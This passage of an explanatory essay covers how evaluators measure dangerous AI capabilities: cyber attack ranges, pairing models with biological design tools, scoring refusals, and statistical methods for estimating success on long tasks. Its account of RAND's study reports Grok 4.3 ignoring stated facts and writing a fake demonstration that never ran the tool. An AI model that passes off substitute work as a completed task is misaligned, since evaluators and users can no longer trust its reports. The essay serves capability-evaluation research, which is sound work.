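Another weakness of whole-task tests is that if a system fails early, the evaluator learns nothing about the steps it never reached, and better supervision cannot fix this.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the study by Folkerts and colleagues, the most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three, so the study gave no evidence of what they could do in more than half of the attack.

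In April, Mythos Preview also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", despite its success in the company network, because it got stuck on sections that involve ordinary IT. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts the following month. The scores don't show whether it had better industrial skills than the April version or got past the IT sections and used skills that both versions had.

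The difference matters for judging the danger, because an attacker skilled in ordinary IT could do the early part alone and use the model only for the industrial equipment.

More runs can solve the problem only if the system sometimes gets through the early part, and they are expensive. If it gets through in 5% of runs, the evaluator needs about 400 runs to see it attempt the later part 20 times. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 400 runs would cost up to $34,000.

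A small token budget can also end a run early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen no complete attacks and little or nothing of how the models handled the final steps.

### Starting a system midway

The obvious remedy is to start the system later in the task. An evaluator could place it at the edge of the industrial network in "Cooling Tower", with the access a successful attacker would have by then, and let it continue to the end. Twenty such runs would give 20 attempts at the industrial part and cost at most $1,700 at the same price. AISI already does something similar at the beginning of its ranges by giving the agent access to the network, so a failure to break in from outside cannot end the test.

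Starting a system midway through the task could also help explain why it stalls. AISI notes that the record of completed steps does not show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or could no longer sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled after step 11. If it could complete the next few steps when started there with a fresh context window, the length of the original run was probably the problem. If it still failed, it more likely lacked the skill for those steps.

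The difficulty is what to give the system at the new starting point. Let A be success in the early part and B success in the later part. The chance of completing the whole task is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of completing the later part after the system has completed the early part itself. A midway start measures something slightly different, because the evaluator has prepared the situation. In the library study, she might hand over the corrected records with neat notes about the merged towns. The notes could do some of the model's thinking for it, and the measured chance would be too high. Or she might leave out something the model would have learned during the search, such as why there are two releases, and the chance would be too low.

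She can reduce this error by saving the computer's state and the agent's own record during runs that succeed in the early part, then restarting from there. If a system never succeeds in the early part, she would have to use a saved state from a stronger model. The stronger model's notes may contain its plan for the rest of the task, which is a reason to run the test both with and without them.

Starting a system midway also reintroduces a guess about its route. An evaluator who places the system at the edge of the industrial network assumes that it would have arrived there, with that access, if it had got past the IT sections. The midway result therefore cannot replace the result of a run from the beginning. For "Cooling Tower", an evaluator could report both how often a model completes the whole attack alone and how often it completes the industrial part after someone else has done the earlier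 steps.

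## The case for testing models and specialised tools in combination

An evaluator who gives one general system the whole task can still miss a capability that appears only when the system works with a specialised tool. For example, a language model may be able to describe what a protein-structure program is for but unable to predict a structure itself. The program can predict structures but can't select which protein is worth studying. An evaluator who tests them separately will find that neither can carry out a protein study, although together they might. Supporters of combination evaluation therefore attribute the capability to the combination and test the model and tool together.

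### Services, collectives and patchworks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of a single artificial mind. Each service does one kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. Complex services combine narrower ones, and some services only choose and coordinate others. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A service that builds new services can fill gaps between the tiles. With enough services and a good way of matching tasks to them, the collection would amount to general intelligence even if most of the services were narrow.

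Drexler's main support for this was the way people organise work. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people learn them at the same time and a company employs both kinds of specialist. He expected similar advantages for machines, and pointed to a translation network in which a managing component had learned to send sentence fragments to a few of the network's thousands of small "expert" networks.

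Drexler recommended starting from a desired behaviour and asking what could produce it, instead of starting from a system and asking how it will behave. He was not writing about evaluation, but an evaluator who applies his method starts from the task and looks for any set of available parts that can do it.

Drexler's 2019 picture of AI is now partly out of date. At the time, separate networks recognised faces, translated and played Go, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. One language model now translates, writes software and analyses data. His argument is stronger for specialised systems that work on something other than language, such as programs that predict protein structures.

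Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, contrasted Drexler's services with a group of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), a term usually taken to mean systems that can do any task people routinely do. The members are much alike, may begin as copies of one system, and can each play several roles. The group can do more than any of its members, just as humanity can do more than any one person. Ngo wrote that the trouble for chimpanzees came from millions of humans who learned from each other, not from one very clever human.

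Testing the members separately is inadequate for different reasons with Drexler's services and Ngo's collective. A specialised service fails the whole task because it lacks most of the skills. A member of a collective has the skills, so testing one member probably shows what kind of work the group can do, but not how much work it can do or how well its members would build on each other's results. If the thousand or more agents that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate are copies of one model, they resemble Ngo's collective more than Drexler's services.

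In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and tools. In their example, one agent coordinates work on a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

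The example is weaker than the hypothesis, because the four agents differ mostly in which tools they have, and one capable model with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could now do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues make a better argument about cost. The strongest general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised agents stay in use even where a general one could replace them. If so, patchworks will keep forming whether or not their combined abilities are needed.

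Under this hypothesis, testing each model at release is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for "collective capability signatures", meaning that a network routinely solves tasks across a wide range of fields that none of its members can solve alone. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can do, how often new partnerships bring new abilities, and whether some agents are settling into a stable, closely connected core. A new coordinating agent could suddenly raise the network's capability even if no other member changes. The network might also include people doing narrow jobs that the agents assign to them.

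Tomašev and colleagues offer no measurements, and their criterion is hard to apply. To show that no member can do a task alone, an evaluator has to test each one separately, with enough elicitation to make its failure convincing. A spontaneous network also has no single developer who would run the tests. Combinations are easier to test in biology, because the specialised tools already exist and evaluators can connect them to a language model in a laboratory.

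### Why biologists want the two tested together

Most assessments of biological risk looked at either language models or specialised tools in isolation, as Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. Evaluators tested language models' knowledge with questions, often multiple-choice, and assessed specialised tools on measures such as how accurately they predicted protein structures.

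Testing models and specialised tools separately made sense while only a trained person could connect the two. Many biological tools have no convenient interface, so the user has to prepare the data, choose the settings, write scripts and interpret technical output. A language model that could only answer questions might advise this person but couldn't take over the work. Agents may be able to take it over because they can run programs.

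*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. The Forum, an industry body whose member companies develop advanced AI, wants evaluations to cover the choice of tools, whole workflows, and repeated rounds of improvement.

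The Forum is concerned about two dangers, which require different comparisons. The first is that an agent may let untrained people get results that a specialist could already get from the tool. To measure this, an evaluator would compare untrained people who have the tool and the agent with untrained people who have only the tool. The second is that an agent may help specialists achieve something new, which an evaluator would measure by comparing specialists with and without the agent. The brief contains no such measurements. It cites a June study by the research organisation RAND as evidence that agents can already choose and operate biological tools.

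### RAND's tests of choosing and operating tools

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models released between February and April 2026. Four were closed models, which run only on their developers' computers: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The other three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

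Lee and colleagues at RAND wrote 61 questions about choosing a tool. Thirty-two were plain questions about what tools do, such as which one would be most useful for generating protein structures. The other 29 described a researcher with a particular goal that carried some risk, and the agent had to work out which tool would serve it. The team put every question to agents that could search the web, once with a list of 53 tools and once without, and repeated each three times.

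On the plain questions, many models scored at or near 80% in both formats. On the scenarios, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals caused some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The scenarios used different questions from the plain set, and these may have been harder, so Lee and colleagues do not conclude that the models know the tools but can't apply that knowledge.

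Lee and colleagues gave agents the code for two specialised tools to test whether they could operate them, with ten attempts at each version of a task. For EVEscape, which forecasts how viral proteins may change, the agents had to reproduce values from a published paper after the team had removed the tables containing them. For ESM3, which generates protein designs, they only had to show they could use the tool. One version of this task used green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that biologists use as a marker. The team scored whether the agents ran the right functions and handled the data properly, but did not test whether any design would work.

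Agents that attempted the tasks could generally do them, but few succeeded every time. Failed attempts often followed a sensible plan and went wrong at one point. On the fluorescent-protein task, Opus 4.7 repeatedly overlooked gaps in a data file. GPT-5.5 submitted results that broke a basic requirement, although the tool's output showed the problem. Grok 4.3 often decided its computer was too weak to run ESM3, despite being told it was sufficient, and wrote a substitute demonstration that never called the tool.

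Extra biological background in the prompt did not reliably help. On the more complicated ESM3 task, the agents did worse as the prompts became more detailed, though refusals by the strongest models make this hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues suspect the added details drew the agents' attention to one data source and away from a more complete one.

Lee and colleagues think that a diligent person could have corrected many of these failures, even without knowing the tool beforehand. For example, telling Grok that the computer was good enough requires no knowledge of biology. Testing only a model and a tool may therefore underestimate what an attentive amateur could do with both. RAND did not test this combination and had no human comparison group. It also tested each tool separately, with the software already installed, while real projects use several tools in a row.

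### ABLE's divided workflow

ABLE comes closer to a complete project. Cai and colleagues at SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, divided one protein-design workflow into a planning task and eight steps. Each model attempted each task ten times. A program scored the eight steps from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a language model graded the plans.

Only one of the eight steps requires the agent to operate a specialised AI model, and another requires it to interpret such a model's output. In two steps, the agent has to name a suitable tool, and the rest involve searching the literature or using ordinary software. The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, named suitable tools every time. Eleven experts, each with a PhD or similar experience, also did the planning task and the two steps that involve specialised models.

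| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Operating a specialised model | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Interpreting a specialised model's output | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Two general models from 2025 could operate a specialist's tool about as well as specialists, and were probably better at interpreting results. The smaller differences mean little, because there were few specialists and they worked without AI help under time limits of one to four hours. Both models were much weaker at developing a design strategy, averaging 0.20 and 0.30.

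ABLE tests a combination, but it does so one step at a time. Each prompt supplies the correct answers from earlier steps, as in the component evaluations that OpenAI and others use to rule out dangers. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole workflow by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on the eight steps. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with at least one perfect attempt at every step. It was perfect every time on four of them, and on the other four its rates were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The estimate for the whole workflow is therefore

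0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

or about 3%. No model actually attempted the eight steps in sequence, so this figure is a forecast. It also counts only perfect scores, and a real project might survive a step that was merely good.

A combination of model and tool can fail before the model uses the tool. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often announced a plan and then stopped without calling any tool. They averaged 0.48 and 0.29 on the step that requires operating the specialised model. When Cai and colleagues excluded the attempts that had stopped early, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.97, higher than the experts'. The models could use the tool well but often didn't start. A better scaffold might fix that with little effort, and an evaluator who reported only the lower averages would have missed that possibility.

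### What a refusal does to the score

Refusals create a similar problem on a larger scale. Seven of the 15 models in ABLE, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task, so Claude Sonnet 4 ranks near the top while newer and more capable Claude models have no score. An earlier abstract of *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, from 2025, reported that three of six models refused every task. ABLE can compare the models that attempted the tasks, but it can't measure how capable the others are.

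In RAND's study, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined most of the tasks that involved viral proteins. Lee and colleagues call these cases "denials" because sometimes the model refused and sometimes a separate filter blocked the request. The result is the same for a user, but the difference matters when measuring capability because a developer can remove a filter without changing the model.

The evaluator has to decide how to count refusals. If a model refuses four of ten tasks, succeeds at three and fails at three, counting refusals as failures gives a score of 30%, which is what a user would experience. Leaving them out gives 50%. Counting them as successes, as OpenAI did in its upper estimate for GPT-6 Astra, gives 70%. Lee and colleagues marked refusals separately but gave no credit for them, while Cai and colleagues left them out. The two studies' scores would therefore not be comparable even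 if the tasks were the same.

Leaving refusals out of the score measures ability accurately only if a model refuses at random. Models refuse riskier requests more often, and if those requests are also harder, the remaining attempts make the model look better than it is. A high refusal rate may also leave very few attempts to score, and a rate of 100% leaves none.

A high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, treats the refusal rate as a misleading basis for ranking them. Some of the prompts are harmless, and a model that refuses those too is not distinguishing safe requests from dangerous ones. Evaluators need to measure separately what a model does when asked and what it could do if it did not refuse. Measuring the second usually requires the developer's help, such as access to a version without refusal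 training.

### Using a specialised tool or doing without one

The laboratory that built ABLE also tested what general agents can do without specialised AI models. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three biology tasks and ordinary software, such as a programming language, a command line, standard biology packages and, for some tasks, web search. In one task the agent writes code for a laboratory robot, and in another it designs DNA fragments to a specification. The third is more sensitive and has no published method to follow.

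Every model that Liu and colleagues could score did better than the median expert on each of the three tasks. On the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00, while biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 0.20. On fragment design, the biologists averaged 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00, though it had refused more than half of the attempts. The best score on the third task was 0.78, and four of the eight models refused all or nearly all of it.

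The comparison favours the models because Liu and colleagues turned each task into a programming problem. They acknowledge that a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. The experts instead had to write code, and they made programming mistakes. Still, the robot scripts also worked outside the simulator. OpenAI's older o4-mini-high wrote scripts for three experiments on a real robot, with a person passing back error messages until the code ran, and all three experiments succeeded.

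ABC-Bench therefore shows general agents doing specialist work with general tools. RAND's operation tests and two of ABLE's steps show general agents working with specialised models. Neither kind of result demonstrates that a capability belongs to the combination. For that, an evaluator has to measure how much the combination adds. If v is the success rate on a task, the gain from combining a model and a tool is

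gain = v(model and tool) − max(v(model), v(tool))

In the library study, a general model might reproduce the published figure in 20% of attempts on its own. A table-cleaning tool run by a fixed script would never reproduce it, because the tool can't search for records or write a report. If the two together succeeded in 70% of attempts with the same token budget, the gain over the model alone would be 50 percentage points. The tool's baseline depends on who or what operates it, and an expert using the tool would set a much higher baseline than the script.

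RAND and ABLE measured only the first term of this formula. This omission may matter less for their operation tasks, where the instructions required the tool, than in a realistic project, where an agent could write its own code instead or look up a published result. A good score in a combination test doesn't prove that the combination produced it. In ABLE, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had the highest score on one step while making little or no use of the tools provided, and Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reciting something from its training data.

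Lee and colleagues guarded against this by modifying the ESM3 code to record when an agent called its main functions. Without that record, Grok's substitute demonstration might have been mistaken for real use of the tool. An evaluator can also find the second term directly by removing the tool and running the test again. If the score stays the same, the general agent has the capability by itself, and testing it alone would have been enough.

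The biology results support a limited version of the argument for testing models and tools together. General agents can choose and operate some specialised tools, so it is unsafe to assume that people without training cannot use a tool. These studies did not measure how much the tools add to what the agents could do without them.

### A million possible sets

Supporters of combination evaluation also have to say which combinations to test. With one model and 20 optional tools, each tool is either in the set or out of it, so the number of possible sets is

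2²⁰ = 1,048,576

including the set with no tools. Ten attempts at each would mean more than ten million attempts, and at one dollar per attempt the bill would exceed $10 million for every model. RAND's list of 53 tools would give about nine quadrillion sets.

Testing all of the million sets would be misleading as well as expensive. If every set had a true success rate of 30%, about six would still succeed in ten out of ten attempts by luck. An evaluator who reported only the best result would wrongly describe a system as perfect. She would have to test the apparent winners again with fresh attempts before trusting their results.

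Most of the million tool sets differ only in tools that are irrelevant to the task, so an evaluator can ignore nearly all of them. Critics can still use the number of sets against the whole approach. If an agent fails with the tools it was given, a defender can always reply that another set might have worked, and nobody can prove the defender wrong. That reply is weak unless the defender gives a reason to expect better results from a particular set.

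Lee and colleagues chose two tools from those that RAND's index rated as high priority, based on maturity, availability and potential for misuse. The index had identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises assessing what each tool can do, how mature and accessible it is, and what its effects might be. This approach is practical, but it judges tools one at a time, which is the problem that combination evaluation is supposed to correct. Two tools that look unimportant separately might be important together, and RAND's index leaves out the ordinary programs that connect one AI tool to the next.

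Starting from the task, as Drexler's approach suggests, partly solves this problem. The evaluator finds the steps where the model fails on its own and adds tools only for those. The model in the earlier library example wrote good reports but could rarely merge double entries, so it needs a table-cleaning tool but not a writing assistant. Grouping tools by function also helps. If the 20 tools fall into five groups of four, and a system needs at most one from each group, each group offers five options (one of the four tools, or none), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sets. If an expert picks the best tool in each group beforehand, only 2⁵ = 32 sets remain.

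An evaluator with 20 tools could give the agent all of them and let it choose, instead of testing each of the roughly one million possible sets. But extra tools can make the agent do worse, because they take up room in the context window and the agent may pick the wrong one, as RAND's agents often did when the question described a realistic goal. The failure rate with all 20 tools therefore doesn't limit how well the agent could do with fewer. A failure with the full set is more convincing if the agent also fails with a short list prepared by an expert.

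If the full set succeeds, the evaluator can find out which tools matter by removing them one at a time and putting back any whose removal lowers the success rate. After 20 rounds she has a small set in which every tool contributes, provided that extra tools do no harm. If two tools do the same job, she will keep only whichever she tests last. She needs more than ten attempts per round, because with ten each, a set that succeeds half the time will tie with or beat one that succeeds 80% of the time in about one comparison in nine.

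For dangerous tasks, an attacker needs only one of the million sets of tools to work, while an evaluator would like to rule out all of them. This advantage is limited because the attacker can't search a million sets either. What a person without training can achieve depends largely on how well the agent chooses tools, so RAND's selection questions matter more than their simple format suggests. An evaluator can approximate that person's position by giving the agent the full list of tools, and a specialist's by giving it the expert's short list. She should repeat both tests when an important new tool or a better coordinating model appears, since a better model could make existing tools more useful.

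## Whether scores on steps predict success on the whole task

Cai and colleagues suggested multiplying step scores to forecast success on ABLE's whole workflow, but did not test the forecast. Other researchers have compared step scores with the results of complete attempts. The step scores sometimes underestimated success and sometimes overestimated it, depending on which steps the evaluator chose and what the system had to work from at each step.

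### Multiplying the chances

The milestone method makes this kind of forecast systematic. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed it for tasks so hard that an agent may never complete one during the test.

Suppose a task T has n milestones, M₁ to Mₙ, and the last one is the finished task. If an agent can reach M₂ only by way of M₁, its chance of reaching M₂ is its chance of reaching M₁ multiplied by its chance of going on from there. Repeating this for every later milestone gives

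P(T) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The evaluator estimates each factor separately by starting the agent as if it had just reached one milestone and counting how often it reaches the next.

The method saves runs because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for several unlikely steps to succeed in the same run. In the library study, suppose a weak model produces a correct, merged table in 10% of attempts and, given such a table, reaches the published figure in 10% of attempts. Its chance of completing the task is 1%. In 100 full runs, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and she learns nothing about the analysis from about 90 of the runs. If she instead makes 100 attempts at each half, at about the same cost, the standard error of her estimate (roughly, how far it typically falls from the true value) drops from 1.0 percentage point to 0.43. She would need more than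 500 full runs to match that.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone estimate of an agent's success rate never varies more than an estimate from the same number of full runs, provided that the agent has to pass every milestone to complete the task.

The method assumes that every success passes through all the milestones in the set order. It also assumes that the agent begins each part from the kind of situation it would have reached by itself. Phuong and colleagues started their agents from a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues picked starting points at random from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone.

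### Successes that miss the milestones

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code, using a command line and solving logic or maths problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should suit the method. They ran GPT-4o on most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on some easier ones, with 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone.

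The milestone estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The true success rate fell inside the 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When every run with the right final answer counted as a success, as it would for most users, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. In one task, a hunt through folders of puzzles, the estimate was 39%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 79% of runs.

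The missing successes came from runs that did not follow the list. An agent can fill in a crossword in any order, and a programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them. Suppose five milestones each have a success rate of 0.8 for an agent that follows the expected route. Multiplying gives

0.8⁵ = 0.33

But if the agent takes another route 40% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, its true success rate is

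0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40

The error grows if the evaluator records attempts that took another route as failures at the first milestone. Her estimate then drops to 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.20, which is half the true rate.

The models in this test are long out of date, but the error comes from the method, and more capable agents probably find more routes that the evaluator did not plan for. The error is also a safety problem because it can make an agent look less capable than it is. When an agent can avoid some milestones, the product of its success rates on them can be lower than its success rate on the whole task, whereas its success rate on one necessary step is an upper limit on that rate.

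The choice of starting point can matter just as much. In the task with the lowest success rate, the agent had to change a program, run it, and change it again. It succeeded in 1 of 100 full runs. Only seven of its 100 attempts at the first change passed, all with poor-quality solutions. The estimated success rate was 0.1% when the agent continued from these solutions and 4.3% when it continued from a person's solution.

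### What an expert's help is worth

If an agent cannot get past a milestone, there is no success rate to multiply. For these cases Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N continuations from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert reads down the list and chooses the first one that should make progress. The further down the expert goes, the more help the agent has received.

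The method converts this help into a probability. A choice at position i in the list costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which corresponds to a factor of

1 / (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first suggestion, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the factors for all the choices gives the estimated chance that the agent would have completed the task alone.

The estimate is flawed because each step's factor can never exceed 1/2, even when the expert accepts the first suggestion and so contributes nothing. If the expert accepts the first suggestion at each of ten steps, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, although the agent might have succeeded nearly every time. Adding a trivial step, such as printing a line of text, halves the estimate without making the task harder. An easy task with many steps can therefore get the same score as a hard task with few, so no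 later correction can turn the scores into reliable probabilities.

Højmark and colleagues relate the method to importance sampling, in which a statistician makes rare events occur more often than normal and then weights each one to compensate. The correct weight is the event's normal probability divided by its probability under the altered procedure. At a step where almost any continuation would work, that ratio is close to 1, not 1/2. On the same ten tasks, the expert method's estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were consistently too low.

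The team also tried to fix this by having the expert count how many of the suggestions would make progress. If nine out of ten would at each of ten steps, the estimate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. This is more sensible than 1 in 1,024, but the expert has to read every suggestion. The calculation also assumes that one unhelpful action makes the whole task fail, so it underestimates agents that notice and correct their mistakes.

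### Counting successes by any route

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from the statistics of rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. This method keeps the main advantage of milestones without requiring every success to pass through them. The evaluator starts many runs and pauses them partway. She copies the promising ones and divides their statistical weight among the copies. She drops some of the others at random and transfers their weight to those she keeps. At the end she adds up the weights of all the successful runs, whatever route they took.

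In the library study, she might start 100 runs with a weight of 0.01 each. At the pause, ten have produced a merged table. She makes ten copies of each, which gives 100 copies with a weight of 0.001. Of the other 90 runs, she keeps 45 at random and doubles their weight to 0.02. If 12 of the copies later succeed, and so does one of the 45 runs without a merged table, her estimate is

12 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.032

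The milestone method would have given 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, because it leaves out the success by the other route. A poor guess about which runs are promising makes the weighted estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average.

Several groups adapted such methods to language models in 2026. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model to decide which half-written replies to continue. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation, a statistical method closely related to the milestone method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a physics technique that also works through a series of increasingly rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that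 importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000.

All four papers study rare outputs, such as a harmful reply, rather than an agent's success at a long task. A half-written reply is easy to copy, but copying an agent's run means duplicating its whole computer as well as its memory. That is possible in a closed simulation, but not once the agent has sent somebody an email. For long agent tasks, the improvement that Højmark and colleagues hoped for is still mostly a proposal.

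### Nine subtasks in ten, half of the tasks

Many evaluators point to the gap between step scores and the whole-task score without multiplying the step scores to see how large a gap to expect. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. Some gap is expected even if an agent has no special difficulty linking the steps. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten only 35% of the time.

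*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on hospital administration, using simulated versions of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Its 135 tasks include requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment and appealing against a refused claim. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of its subtasks.

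In the most favourable setting, with general guidance on using the websites and a text version of each page, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of tasks. Tasks average 12.6 subtasks each, so if success on each subtask were independent, the agent would complete only about 25% of tasks (0.897^12.6 ≈ 0.25). It completed about twice that many, which is the rate expected if each task had six independent subtasks (0.897⁶ ≈ 0.52).

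The difference is even larger in the main setting, where agents worked from screenshots. Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's own software for controlling a computer, passed 78.4% of subtasks and completed 36.3% of tasks. Multiplication predicts about 5%. (Variation in the number of subtasks would raise both predictions somewhat.)

The likely explanation is that the failures cluster within tasks. An agent that never downloads a document cannot attach it to a form or fax it to a supplier, so one omission makes it fail several subtasks in the same task and none in the others. In an invented example, an agent passes every subtask in half of its tasks and 80% of them in the other half, so its average is 90%. With ten subtasks per task, multiplying that average by itself across the subtasks gives a predicted success rate of 35%. The actual rate is about 55%, because the agent completes all of the tasks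 in the first half and 11% of those in the second.

Bedi and colleagues take the gap to mean that agents can carry out single actions but struggle to complete whole workflows. The two percentages alone do not support this, because the agents completed more whole tasks than they would have if each step succeeded or failed independently. The transcripts are better evidence. They show that agents avoided handling files, forgot details they had not written down, and rarely went back for information they had missed.

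A higher subtask score also does not guarantee more completed tasks. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's computer-control software, passed 82.8% of subtasks and Opus 4.6 passed 78.4%. But GPT-5.4 completed 36 of the 135 tasks, judging by its results for each type of task, while Opus completed 49. With so few tasks, the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, but an evaluator who looked only at subtask scores would have chosen GPT-5.4.

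Requiring a pass on every subtask also magnifies grading errors. A language model graded 521 of the subtasks, or about four per task, and disagreed with human reviewers 7% of the time. If every disagreement were a correct subtask marked as failed, nearly a quarter of perfect attempts would count as failures. The true effect is probably smaller, because the grader can also pass bad work and the human reviewers disagreed with each other just as often.

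### Turns scored from a perfect history

The subtask scores in HealthAdminBench come from complete runs, so they may already reflect the agent's earlier mistakes. Tests that supply a correct starting point for every step can instead predict too much success. Suppose a longer version of the library study has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time when the evaluator supplies tidy tables and full notes. Multiplying these rates predicts that the model will complete the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In a real run, the model works from its own tables and notes, which are good enough to pass but have confusing column names and missing details. If these flaws reduce its success rate to 85% per step, it will complete the task about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

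Laskar, Fu and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in customer support in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026). They further trained four small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on example conversations. In the turn-by-turn test, each model saw the correct conversation so far and produced the next reply or tool call. In the full test, it had to continue from its own earlier turns.

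The extra training raised the average success rate per turn from 28.5% to 47.7%. In the full test, 77 conversations required tools. Before training, no model completed any of them. After training, one model completed three, another completed eight, and the other two still completed none. A language model that also checked for policy violations and missing information judged that none of the 77 had gone well for any model.

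Laskar and colleagues conclude that turn scores are not a reliable substitute for a test of the whole conversation. But the multiplication rule also predicts little success here. The best model got 54.6% of its turns right, and half of the conversations had six or more decisions. At that rate, the model would get six decisions in a row right about 3% of the time (0.546⁶), or in roughly two conversations out of 77. These results therefore don't show how much the models' own mistakes harmed their later turns. Measuring that would require models with turn scores high enough to predict frequent success.

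The more useful finding is that the average hid how the models did on tool calls, which the task required. Most turns were plain text, and the models improved a great deal at those. After training, the best model made exactly the right tool call 18.1% of the time, the next 13.9%, and the other two 1.8% and 0%. In the same order, they completed eight, three, zero and zero conversations. An evaluator who had looked at tool calls instead of the average would have known which models could not do the job.

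The full test may also have been too strict. It accepted only the reference tool calls and used a simulated customer with fixed lines, so it could reject other valid solutions, as fixed milestones do.

### The failure rate during a long task

Evaluators who want to forecast very long tasks often have no list of steps to multiply. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the rule that needs only the length of the task. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the work, measured by how long a person would take. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

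P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

With a constant failure rate, an agent's half-life should be about 3.1 times the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and about 70 times the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about four. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and for the six models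 from late 2025 and 2026 in METR's October figures, the ratio ranges from 4.3 to 10.3.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. He credited a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one extra parameter, k:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

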